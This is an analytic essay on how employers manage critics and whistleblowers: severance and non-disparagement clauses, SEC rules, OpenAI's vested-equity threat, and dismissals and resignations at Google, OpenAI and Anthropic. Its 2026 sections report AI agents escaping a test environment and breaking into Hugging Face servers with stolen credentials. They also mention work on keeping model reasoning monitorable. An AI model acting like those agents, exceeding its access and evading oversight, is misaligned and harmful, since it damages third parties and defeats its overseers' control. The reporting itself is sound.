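People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether to work for the companies building it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers would struggle to solve them without access to such systems. On this view, someone who refuses to work on the most advanced systems gives up the chance to do some of the most important research. The argument could be right even though Anthropic has an interest in making it, since it wants to hire these people.

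In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the online forum LessWrong, argued against working at OpenAI and urged 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, to stop listing jobs there. He thought the company's conduct had been too reckless and untrustworthy for others to keep sending it talented people. 80,000 Hours continued to list safety jobs at OpenAI because it thought people in them could still do a great deal of good.

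Much of this disagreement depends on the premises of the replacement argument. If a safety researcher turns down a job, the company may hire someone equally worried about AI and almost as able, so she would have added little by accepting. An engineer who makes models more capable may say that someone else would do the work anyway. That reduces the harm she can be blamed for causing, but it also suggests that threatening to leave would give her little influence over the company.

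Newland's experience is a warning for safety researchers in particular. A researcher who fixes a model's most obvious faults makes it safer, but may also lead managers to release it sooner, before anyone has found the less obvious ones. Her presence may also reassure regulators, as Ball's reassured his colleagues. These risks are smaller if she can publish her findings, and if she and her colleagues have agreed which broken safety commitment would make them all resign and have told their managers.

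## How organisations manage the departure of critics

The sixth premise of the argument that organisations lose their critics is that employers manage departures so that leavers say little. An employer can bring about a critic's departure by abolishing her job or building a disciplinary case against her, then use a contract to limit what she says. These methods also have ordinary uses, so a dismissal letter or secrecy clause by itself is weak evidence that an employer meant to silence a critic.

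### Taking away the job

A manager at a Wells Fargo branch in the Los Angeles area told his superiors and the bank's ethics line that he suspected two bankers he supervised of fraud. The bank removed him from his position and gave him 90 days to find another at the bank. He could not find one, and the bank dismissed him in 2010. According to the US Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Wells Fargo to reinstate whistleblower, fully restore lost earnings* (2017), he had received positive appraisals before this and had been unable to find work in banking since his dismissal. OSHA concluded that his reports had contributed to the dismissal and ordered the bank to take him back and pay about $5.4 million.

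Wells Fargo disagreed and asked for a full hearing, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017). The order was preliminary, and no judge had yet heard the evidence. A few months later OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate another branch manager, who had reported violations of consumer finance laws, and to pay her $577,500, according to EHS Today's *Wells Fargo Must Reinstate, Pay Back Wages to Former Branch Manager*. Two orders against one bank in the same year are notable because OSHA upholds so few of these complaints. Many other employees told similar stories about the ethics line, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017), although these were their own accounts.

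Employers often have good reasons to abolish a job. A bank that closes a branch no longer needs its manager, and 90 days to look for another post is then a benefit. To tell a genuine reason from a pretext, an investigator can check whether the plan to cut the job came before the employee's report, whether the work disappeared or a colleague took it over, and whether the employer seriously considered the employee for vacancies. The Wells Fargo manager's good appraisals make it harder to blame poor performance, but they would not rule out a genuine reorganisation.

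### Building a case against the critic

Some critics are bad at their jobs. A fair employer warns them, gives specific examples and lets them respond. A record of poor performance is more convincing if it began before the employee raised her concern than if her ratings fell sharply soon afterwards. An investigator should also ask whether the employer treats other employees the same way. If a company dismisses a critic over a late expense claim but overlooks late claims from everyone else, the late claim is probably not the real reason for the dismissal.

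Comparing many employees can reveal a pattern that no single file shows. Suppose a bank dismisses 4% of its staff each year for poor work, but dismisses 12 of the 100 employees who called its ethics line. About four of those dismissals would be normal, so eight need another explanation. The bank may have punished people for calling. But some employees may have called because they expected to lose their jobs and hoped a report would protect them, in which case the warnings in their files would be older than the calls. Even if the bank did punish callers, the totals would not show which ones.

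An individual case is therefore hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) makes this point about an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed for alleged discrimination. She denies the allegation.

### Paying for silence

Contracts restrict what former employees can say in two main ways. A confidentiality agreement covers secret information, while a non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even if the facts are public. Suppose a car engineer has seen an unpublished test in which the brakes performed well. A confidentiality agreement would forbid her to reveal the result, but a non-disparagement clause would not, because it is not criticism. Only the non-disparagement clause would stop her from calling the company's published recall figures disgraceful.

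In December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske Bank's Baltic trading unit, reported suspected money laundering at the bank's Estonian branch to senior executives. The following April he warned them that he would go to Estonia's financial intelligence unit unless the bank promised a full investigation. Executives replied that nobody had found breaches of Estonian law. He resigned, and on 28 April 2014 he signed an exit agreement that required confidentiality. Bloomberg reported that the bank later admitted that much of the $230 billion that had flowed through the branch was probably illicit.

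In *Response to Questionnaire*, Wilkinson (2018) told the European Parliament that he had left voluntarily because of his ethical concerns, with no disciplinary action pending. But he also considered that the bank had compelled him to resign by failing to act on his reports. The bank gave him a severance payment, to which he had no contractual right, on condition that he sign an agreement limiting what he could say afterwards. That condition made his departure a managed exit, whether it was voluntary or forced. When lawmakers asked why he had signed, he said he had decided to take a senior executive's word and "take the money", Insurance Journal reports.

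The text of the agreement appears in Wilkinson's *Money Laundering in the EU Banking Sector* (2018). It covered banking secrets and information about "the ways Danske Bank is conducting its business in the Baltics", and had no end date. Another clause kept the agreement itself and the reasons for his departure secret, except where the law required disclosure. This exception did not cover disclosures that the law permits but does not require, which often include telling a prosecutor about a crime.

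Danske denied buying Wilkinson's silence. A spokesman told Bloomberg that the bank could not and would not pay employees to keep quiet about potentially illegal acts, and that no employee's contract prevented them from going to the police. Yet in 2018 the bank gave him permission to speak to one set of authorities at a time: the Danish regulator in June, the Estonian one in July, and American authorities and two parliaments in October. He says it never gave him permission to speak to the Estonian prosecutor. If he had always been free to talk to the authorities, it is hard to see why he needed these permissions. The bank's best answer is that he also had duties under general law, such as data protection, which it had no power to waive.

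Severance often has an innocent purpose, since it helps someone through unemployment and settles any dispute about the dismissal. It looks more like hush money if the employer offers it only to people who have complained, pays them more than other leavers, or refuses to say plainly that they can talk to regulators. Wilkinson signed 20 days after threatening to report the bank, which is suspicious, although any bank would expect a departing trader to protect its customers' secrets.

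### Legal limits on secrecy agreements

In the United States, the SEC restricts confidentiality agreements through Rule 21F-17, which followed the Dodd-Frank Act. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains that the rule forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to contact SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to JD Supra, the wording of a proposed agreement may be enough on its own to break the rule, and the SEC applies the rule to private companies as well as listed ones.

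The penalties have varied enormously:

| Company | Year | Penalty | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | $130,000 | First case under the rule |
| Activision Blizzard | 2023 | $35 million | Also covered poor controls for handling workplace complaints |
| D.E. Shaw | 2023 | $10 million | Largest penalty for this violation alone at the time |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | $18 million | Agreements with clients, not employees |
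| Foot Locker | 2026 | $148,000 | Departing staff gave up whistleblower awards |

For years the penalties never exceeded a few hundred thousand dollars. National Law Review's *SEC’s Record Sanction Against JP Morgan for Impeding Whistleblowing* argues that companies could see such a penalty as a smaller risk than an employee who talked to the SEC. The Foot Locker penalty was small again. About 148 departing employees had signed the agreements, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), so the company paid roughly $1,000 for each.

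Foot Locker's agreement allowed former staff to take part in SEC investigations but required them to give up any award, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) explains. Such a clause can still deter people from reporting, because a tip may end their career and the possible award may be what makes the risk worth taking. Courts have never decided whether the disputed wording impedes whistleblowers, because every company that the SEC has accused under the rule has settled (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

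The rule also protects only communication with the SEC, so it does not cover a former employee who criticises a company in a newspaper or tells a charity about a danger that involves no securities violation.

In Britain, a secrecy agreement already cannot prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, as a UK government factsheet confirms. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds a broader ban for particular subjects, which will void any term that stops a worker from alleging harassment or discrimination, or from describing how the employer responded. The ban should take effect in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The government has consulted on which agreements to exempt. Sexual harassment has been a subject of protected disclosures since 6 April 2026, as CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes* explains.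 The new ban does not cover warnings about unsafe products, so a British engineer who wants to give the public such a warning must rely on the older protection.

### OpenAI's threat to vested equity

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise silence in return for keeping equity they had already earned. Employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, and they assumed that vested equity was theirs to keep. But exit documents obtained by the news site Vox included a separation letter that required leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. The accompanying agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for life and from revealing that the agreement existed, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

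OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative repeated the deadline. Another employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. The company then told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, which are occasional sales where staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. By excluding him, OpenAI could prevent him from getting any money for his equity without taking it away.

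Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign. In May he revealed on the LessWrong forum that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

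Vox published its first report on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so. Vox then reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents in April 2023 that gave the company wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had signed the separation letter, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman may have signed the documents without reading every clause, but his signatures show that the terms had approval from the top of the company.

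OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from existing clauses, unless the clause bound both sides. In a memo it confirmed that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, even for people who had refused to sign. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity, but when he refused to sign, he could not have known that he would.

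Because the agreements were secret, it was hard to check who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, invited former employees who were not bound by one to say so publicly, so that readers could interpret the silence of the rest. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, according to a post that AIWI cites, but AIWI found only five who had disclosed their release. The others may still be bound, or they may be free and see no reason to announce it.

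Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC in June 2024 that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they wrote to the SEC's chair, asking the agency to swiftly enforce its rules against agreements that discourage reports to regulators. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, who also represented Wilkinson, said the SEC had responded. In *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, The Washington Post said it could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and AIWI found no publicly disclosed action. Publicity, by contrast, led OpenAI to change the agreements within weeks.

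Companies have a good reason to cancel unvested shares when people leave, because those shares are meant to reward future work. When an exit agreement involves vested equity, the test is whether the employee receives anything new for signing. OpenAI's departing employees received only what they had already earned, so the exchange was much closer to a penalty than to severance. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

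### Anthropic's former clauses

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, but on milder terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said their routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that it had been removing the clauses since 1 June. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He later added that Anthropic would still honour its own obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

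Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, has published parts of his agreement with the company. He received cash and had no equity to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him. The non-disparagement clause applied to both sides and allowed protected disclosures, as well as reports of crimes to the police and of regulatory breaches to regulators. But both sides had to keep the agreement's existence secret. McCandlish regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but the text Nanda published clearly barred him from doing so.

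Anthropic released him when he asked. Nanda then said that he was broadly a fan of the company but worried about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward and intensify competition between developers. He also wrote that he had "undervalued my ability to speak freely" when he signed. The public had lost some moderate criticism from a well-informed person who mostly liked his former employer, which shows that not everyone who signs is hiding a scandal.

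### Enforcement by private arbitration

Many exit agreements send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and it keeps trade secrets and personal details out of public records. But in a non-disparagement case, the arbitrator mainly decides whether the former employee broke the contract, and even a true statement can break it.

Facebook, now called Meta, dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017. In *Complaint*, Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges that the company did so while she was gathering evidence that her boss had sexually harassed her. She says she could claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses and keep health cover for herself and her children only if she signed a severance agreement. The agreement contained a non-disparagement clause and required arbitration. Meta says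 she agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that criticises Meta's leaders. Meta says the book is full of inaccuracies and breaks her agreement with the company (Fortune, 2026). Meta asked for an emergency ruling, and TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment* reports that the arbitrator found its contract claim likely to succeed. He temporarily barred her from promoting the book and from criticising Meta, according to The Next Web's *Sarah Wynn-Williams sues Meta over efforts to keep her quiet* (2026). He could not stop the book because its publisher had never signed the agreement.

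Wynn-Williams did not present her side before this ruling. PPC Land reports her claim that Meta sent its notice to an email address she had not used in years. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach, so 16 breaches would cost her more than the payout. In March 2026 it asked for further sanctions over her public appearances, although she says she never mentioned Meta or the book at any of them. She sued in June to have the order lifted, and the two sides argued before a federal judge in August.

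An employer that has paid for a promise can reasonably ask an arbitrator to enforce it. Enforcement looks more like punishment if the employer pursues remarks that do not mention the employer, or demands damages unrelated to its losses. Charging a fixed sum for each breach does not prove that enforcement is punitive, because damage to a reputation is hard to measure. Wynn-Williams points out that Meta did not sue for defamation, to which truth is a complete defence. But a contract claim would have been easier to win even if the book were false, so Meta's choice is weak evidence of who is right.

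### The price of silence

An employee who cares only about the terms of a confidentiality agreement will sign it if the payment is worth more to her than the freedom to speak. Suppose ten people leave a company knowing about the same fault in its product. The first values the freedom to speak about it at $10,000, the second at $20,000, and so on up to $100,000. If the company offers each of them $75,000 for silence, seven sign and three refuse. At $95,000, only one refuses.

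The public then hears from only three of the ten critics, and those three are unusually determined, valuing speaking at an average of $90,000, compared with $55,000 for the whole group. The company can call them extremists, and outsiders may believe the company because they never hear from the more moderate critics who agreed with the three.

Whether departing critics accept money to stay silent depends on their savings as well as their conviction. Two engineers may be equally worried about a fault, but one with a month's rent in the bank may accept $20,000 while one with a paid-off house refuses $150,000. Kokotajlo's refusal stands out because he risked most of his family's wealth, which suggests he objected very strongly. A company whose only public critics are rich or extraordinarily committed may have many other critics who could not afford to refuse.

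The price of silence also depends on how much the employee values speaking, rather than on how much it would benefit everyone else. An organisation can pay $75,000 to hide a fault that would cost customers $10 million if the person who knows about it values speaking at less than $75,000. If several people know, each may sign away the right to speak in the hope that somebody else will refuse.

Threatening vested equity is especially dangerous because it can cost the company nothing. In the example, the company pays the seven signers a total of $525,000. If it instead threatened to take $75,000 of vested equity from each leaver, the same seven would sign without being paid. Having to pay severance gives an employer some reason to ask whether a person's silence is worth buying, so an employer that only has to make threats can demand silence from everyone.

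Nobody knows how often employers do these things to critics. The most effective agreements stay secret, so most known cases are ones where somebody eventually spoke. Employers also give standard terms to many people who have no complaint, so the 148 signers at Foot Locker and the hundreds at OpenAI should not all be counted as silenced critics. Although the cases do not show that most critics leave under such terms, they do show that some employers shape departures in the way the sixth premise describes, and that a critic can be silenced by a standard contract that wasn't written with her in mind.

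### Why employers want secrecy and closure

Employers have legitimate reasons to limit what leavers say. A former engineer could give a rival an unpublished design, and a former banker could expose customers' private accounts. A resentful employee may make unfair accusations that the company cannot rebut without revealing confidential details about other staff. The UK government's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a statement announcing a consultation, accepts that secrecy agreements can protect sensitive commercial interests but opposes their use to cover up misconduct.

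Both sides may also want a dispute to end. An employee who settles a harassment claim may not want future employers to read about it, and a mutual non-disparagement clause stops her old boss from calling her a troublemaker. If employers could not pay for confidentiality and non-disparagement, some would offer less severance or fight more claims in court, which would hurt employees who never wanted to speak publicly.

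Most of these interests justify confidentiality much better than they justify a lifelong ban on criticism. A company can forbid people to reveal a design without forbidding them to call its managers reckless. It can settle a personal dispute confidentially and leave the employee free to discuss the safety of its products. An exception for reports to regulators helps, but it may not be enough when the dangerous conduct is lawful. Even with such an exception, Nanda's agreement gave him no clear right to tell the public that Anthropic was taking lawful risks he thought unwise.

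## What has happened to critics at AI developers

The best-known critics of frontier AI developers include seven people whom Google or OpenAI dismissed and five who resigned publicly. The companies deny dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and outsiders have seldom seen the evidence that would show whether this is true.

### Two dismissals at Google

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied AI ethics. With several colleagues they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and said she would arrange a date to leave if it refused. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately. It also objected to an email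 to colleagues in which she had criticised its diversity efforts.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. She had offered to leave under certain conditions but had not yet resigned, and Google chose the date, so her account is more accurate. Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said her paper ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described. He may have been right, but a weak paper is normally a reason to ask for revisions, not to part with its author. The paper came out in March 2021.

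Mitchell publicly defended Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to news reports, she had been using a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts could be true. An employee who suspects retaliation needs evidence of it, but collecting that evidence may break a rule and give her employer a reason to dismiss her.

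The dismissals did not silence everyone. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, though signing with so many colleagues is much safer than objecting alone. The chief executive apologised for how Gebru's departure had made some staff feel, and Google later changed its procedures for sensitive departures.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety research at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) recounts that he disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a podcast interview that June, he said he had removed anything sensitive before sharing it. He also said he had earlier sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI protected its secrets poorly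 against foreign spies, and that the company had told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he gave a document to outsiders, but disagree about whether it was confidential and whether the memo made his punishment harsher. If his account of the memo is correct, OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint about the document and still have retaliated for the memo by dismissing him instead of giving him a warning.

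Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that wrote the rules for how people may use the company's products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow sexual content, and that OpenAI had dismissed her in January for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

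Outsiders are even less able to judge this case than Aschenbrenner's. An expert could in principle review a disputed document, but publishing evidence of discrimination would expose the colleague who complained. That gives OpenAI a good reason to say little, though the same reason would be just as convenient if the complaint were a pretext.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The dismissals of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in 2026 followed a serious security failure. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. ABC News reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information they needed for a task.

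OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate: METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether people could lose control of AI systems, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they examined internal records of the hack and revealed more about its scale. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), they had only six days, and critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and access.

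Two of the three researchers worked on this investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Balesni was also working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehaviour. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to the letter the three later wrote, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for such a slowdown.

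### The phone checks and the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source, according to Free Press Journal, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. That month the security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

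OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. This evidence is ambiguous, because someone leaking secrets would want messages to disappear, but so would many people who value privacy. The setting also leaves an innocent person unable to use the deleted messages to show that the conversation was harmless.

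OpenAI dismissed all three around 1 October. Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Each of the three says OpenAI gave a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
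| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting |

Wang said she had asked the IT department to remove the access once she no longer needed it, but that it had not. She said she then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, without details of what he had said or when.

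On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, says they denied leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that OpenAI's policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that Balesni had kept his managers informed, had the support of executives and board members, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

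### OpenAI's account

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, a research leader praised their safety work and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. The company also agreed with their letter's recommendations to bring in outside safety auditors, keep models monitorable and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others.

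Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR. This conflicts with what Korbak says he was told. When TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken and how the company protects people who raise concerns, OpenAI did not directly answer.

A company has good reasons to guard the design of its best model, and employees who leak it can do real damage. A few weeks before the Signal chats became public, police had arrested a man on suspicion of bugging an OpenAI meeting room, so the company's security team had possible spying to worry about as well as embarrassing articles. OpenAI may also be unable to say publicly what the researchers shared without revealing the secret. But it could tell the researchers privately, and Balesni publicly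 invited it to write to them with any specific concerns. He predicted that it would not, because he thought the stated reason was a pretext.

### Weighing the two accounts

The three cases differ enough that OpenAI could be right about one and wrong about another. Wang accepts that she opened the email, so the dispute is about whether her explanation excuses it. Balesni accepts that he shared material, so his case depends largely on whether he had removed the sensitive parts. In Korbak's case, nobody has publicly identified a message that broke a rule.

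The timing fits both accounts. The three had campaigned inside OpenAI for models that outsiders could scrutinise, and in September each had posted publicly about safety or about slowing development, which would have given managers a motive to get rid of them. But the company may have started looking for a leak when it did simply because of the article about Astra. It would help to know how the security team chose whose phones to check. The inquiry would look routine if the team questioned everybody who knew about the design, but much worse if it started with the people who had complained about it.

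It would also help to know how OpenAI treats other employees who do the same things. Suppose 50 of its research staff regularly discuss their work with outside experts on Signal, and the company checks only three of their phones. It would probably find breaches on all three, and it might have found them on the other 47 too. The breaches would be real, but they would not explain why these three people lost their jobs.

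Calling for slower development does not seem to be enough to get someone dismissed, since more than a thousand people at AI companies had signed the July letter. The three were more unusual in how closely they worked with outside evaluators. The rules for that work were also the least settled, because companies had only just begun to give evaluators access. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to expand evaluators' access.

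On the available evidence, it is reasonable to suspect retaliation but not to assert it. Bot Mutiny notes that no outside review had tested either account. The researchers have given more detail than the company, which counts slightly in their favour because detailed claims are easier to disprove.

### Effects on colleagues and on Congress

The three wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is weaker evidence of a chilling effect than testimony from people still at OpenAI would be, because the three had left and had an interest in making the claim. But there is a plausible mechanism. An employee who knows that she may discuss test results with METR, but not model designs, can keep discussing the results. If she sees a colleague dismissed over his contact with METR and cannot find out what he did wrong, her safest course is to avoid METR altogether, which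 stops conversations that the company says it wants.

Forlini reports that the three also feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors can see. OpenAI says its commitment to outside evaluators has not changed. This is one of the few parts of the dispute that outsiders can check over time, by seeing how much access METR and others receive.

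On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions and gave Altman until 13 November to answer.

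These members can ask questions but cannot force OpenAI to answer, since only a committee can issue a subpoena. In an earlier request, on 10 August, Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security failures. Both companies replied, but Casar called OpenAI's answer insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). California's attorney general has more power, and he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. It is unclear whether he will look at how the company treats its staff.

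Journalists who covered the dispute in October reported no lawsuit by any of the three. One lawyer Nolan quotes doubted that whistleblower law covered disclosures to private safety groups, so the lack of a lawsuit would be weak evidence that OpenAI had treated them fairly.

### Public resignations

People who resign can choose when to speak and what about, and the five best-known resignations concerned very different problems.

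Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he continued his research and kept criticising OpenAI. His resignation was both exit and voice, but it also moved a critic from one developer to a rival that already had a reputation for caution.

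The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. Wired later reported that his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between doing rigorous research on AI's economic effects and advocating for the company. People close to the team told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings about jobs. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. Readers cannot check the allegation against OpenAI's published papers, because it concerns what the company did not publish.

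Zoë Hitzig, one of two researchers who resigned in the same week of February 2026, left OpenAI as it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she argued that people had told the chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and that a company paid by advertisers would be tempted to exploit this. OpenAI said that advertisers could not see users' conversations and that advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig was mainly predicting where the incentive would lead, so her argument and OpenAI's statement could both be right for now. She was a critic but probably not a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition, because she had not exposed a hidden practice.

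Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, published a letter saying that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions. Newspapers treated the letter as a warning about Anthropic, but he described no particular decision, so a regulator would have had nothing specific to investigate.

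### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By superintelligence he meant systems that exceed human abilities and could hack anything or acquire real power. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

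Neither company immediately commented. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", which is almost exactly what Coxon denied. His claim was a judgement about priorities that no single document could prove or refute. But over the summer both companies had themselves announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

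Sceptics have long suspected that talk of AI catastrophe is advertising, because it makes a company's products sound powerful. Coxon said his fears were not a marketing stunt. His resignation makes this somewhat more credible, because people who leave a company have less to gain from its reputation, though they may still hold shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who already supported regulation, agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon later repeated his warning in testimony. The director of AI policy at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said that members of Congress routinely voiced concern about AI but had failed to pass federal safeguards.

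Coxon's effect on Congress is hard to separate from that of the incidents. Casar and his colleagues had demanded information from both companies four weeks before Coxon resigned, so some lawmakers were already paying attention. NPR reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. The hack could therefore have caused both the resignation and much of the political reaction that people attribute to the resignation. Coxon probably did most to reach people who had not followed the technical reports. Four days after Coxon's posts, Altman promised to admit more outside evaluators, but Anthropic had announced a similar step, which may have influenced him as much as Coxon's warning did.

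The two employees who agreed with Coxon criticised Anthropic under their own names while still working there, which suggests that fear had not silenced everybody at the company.

### Safety teams that OpenAI dissolved

A company can weaken its critics without dismissing them, by breaking up the team that gave them a role. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and its later report, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), describe these changes:

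| Team | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved it when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months and made its leader "chief futurist" |
| Safety systems | July 2026 | OpenAI put it under a head of research and safety, and its own head left |
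| Preparedness | July 2026 | OpenAI divided its work among other teams, but denies disbanding it |

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power to the team's work. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. Brundage said he was leaving OpenAI partly because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

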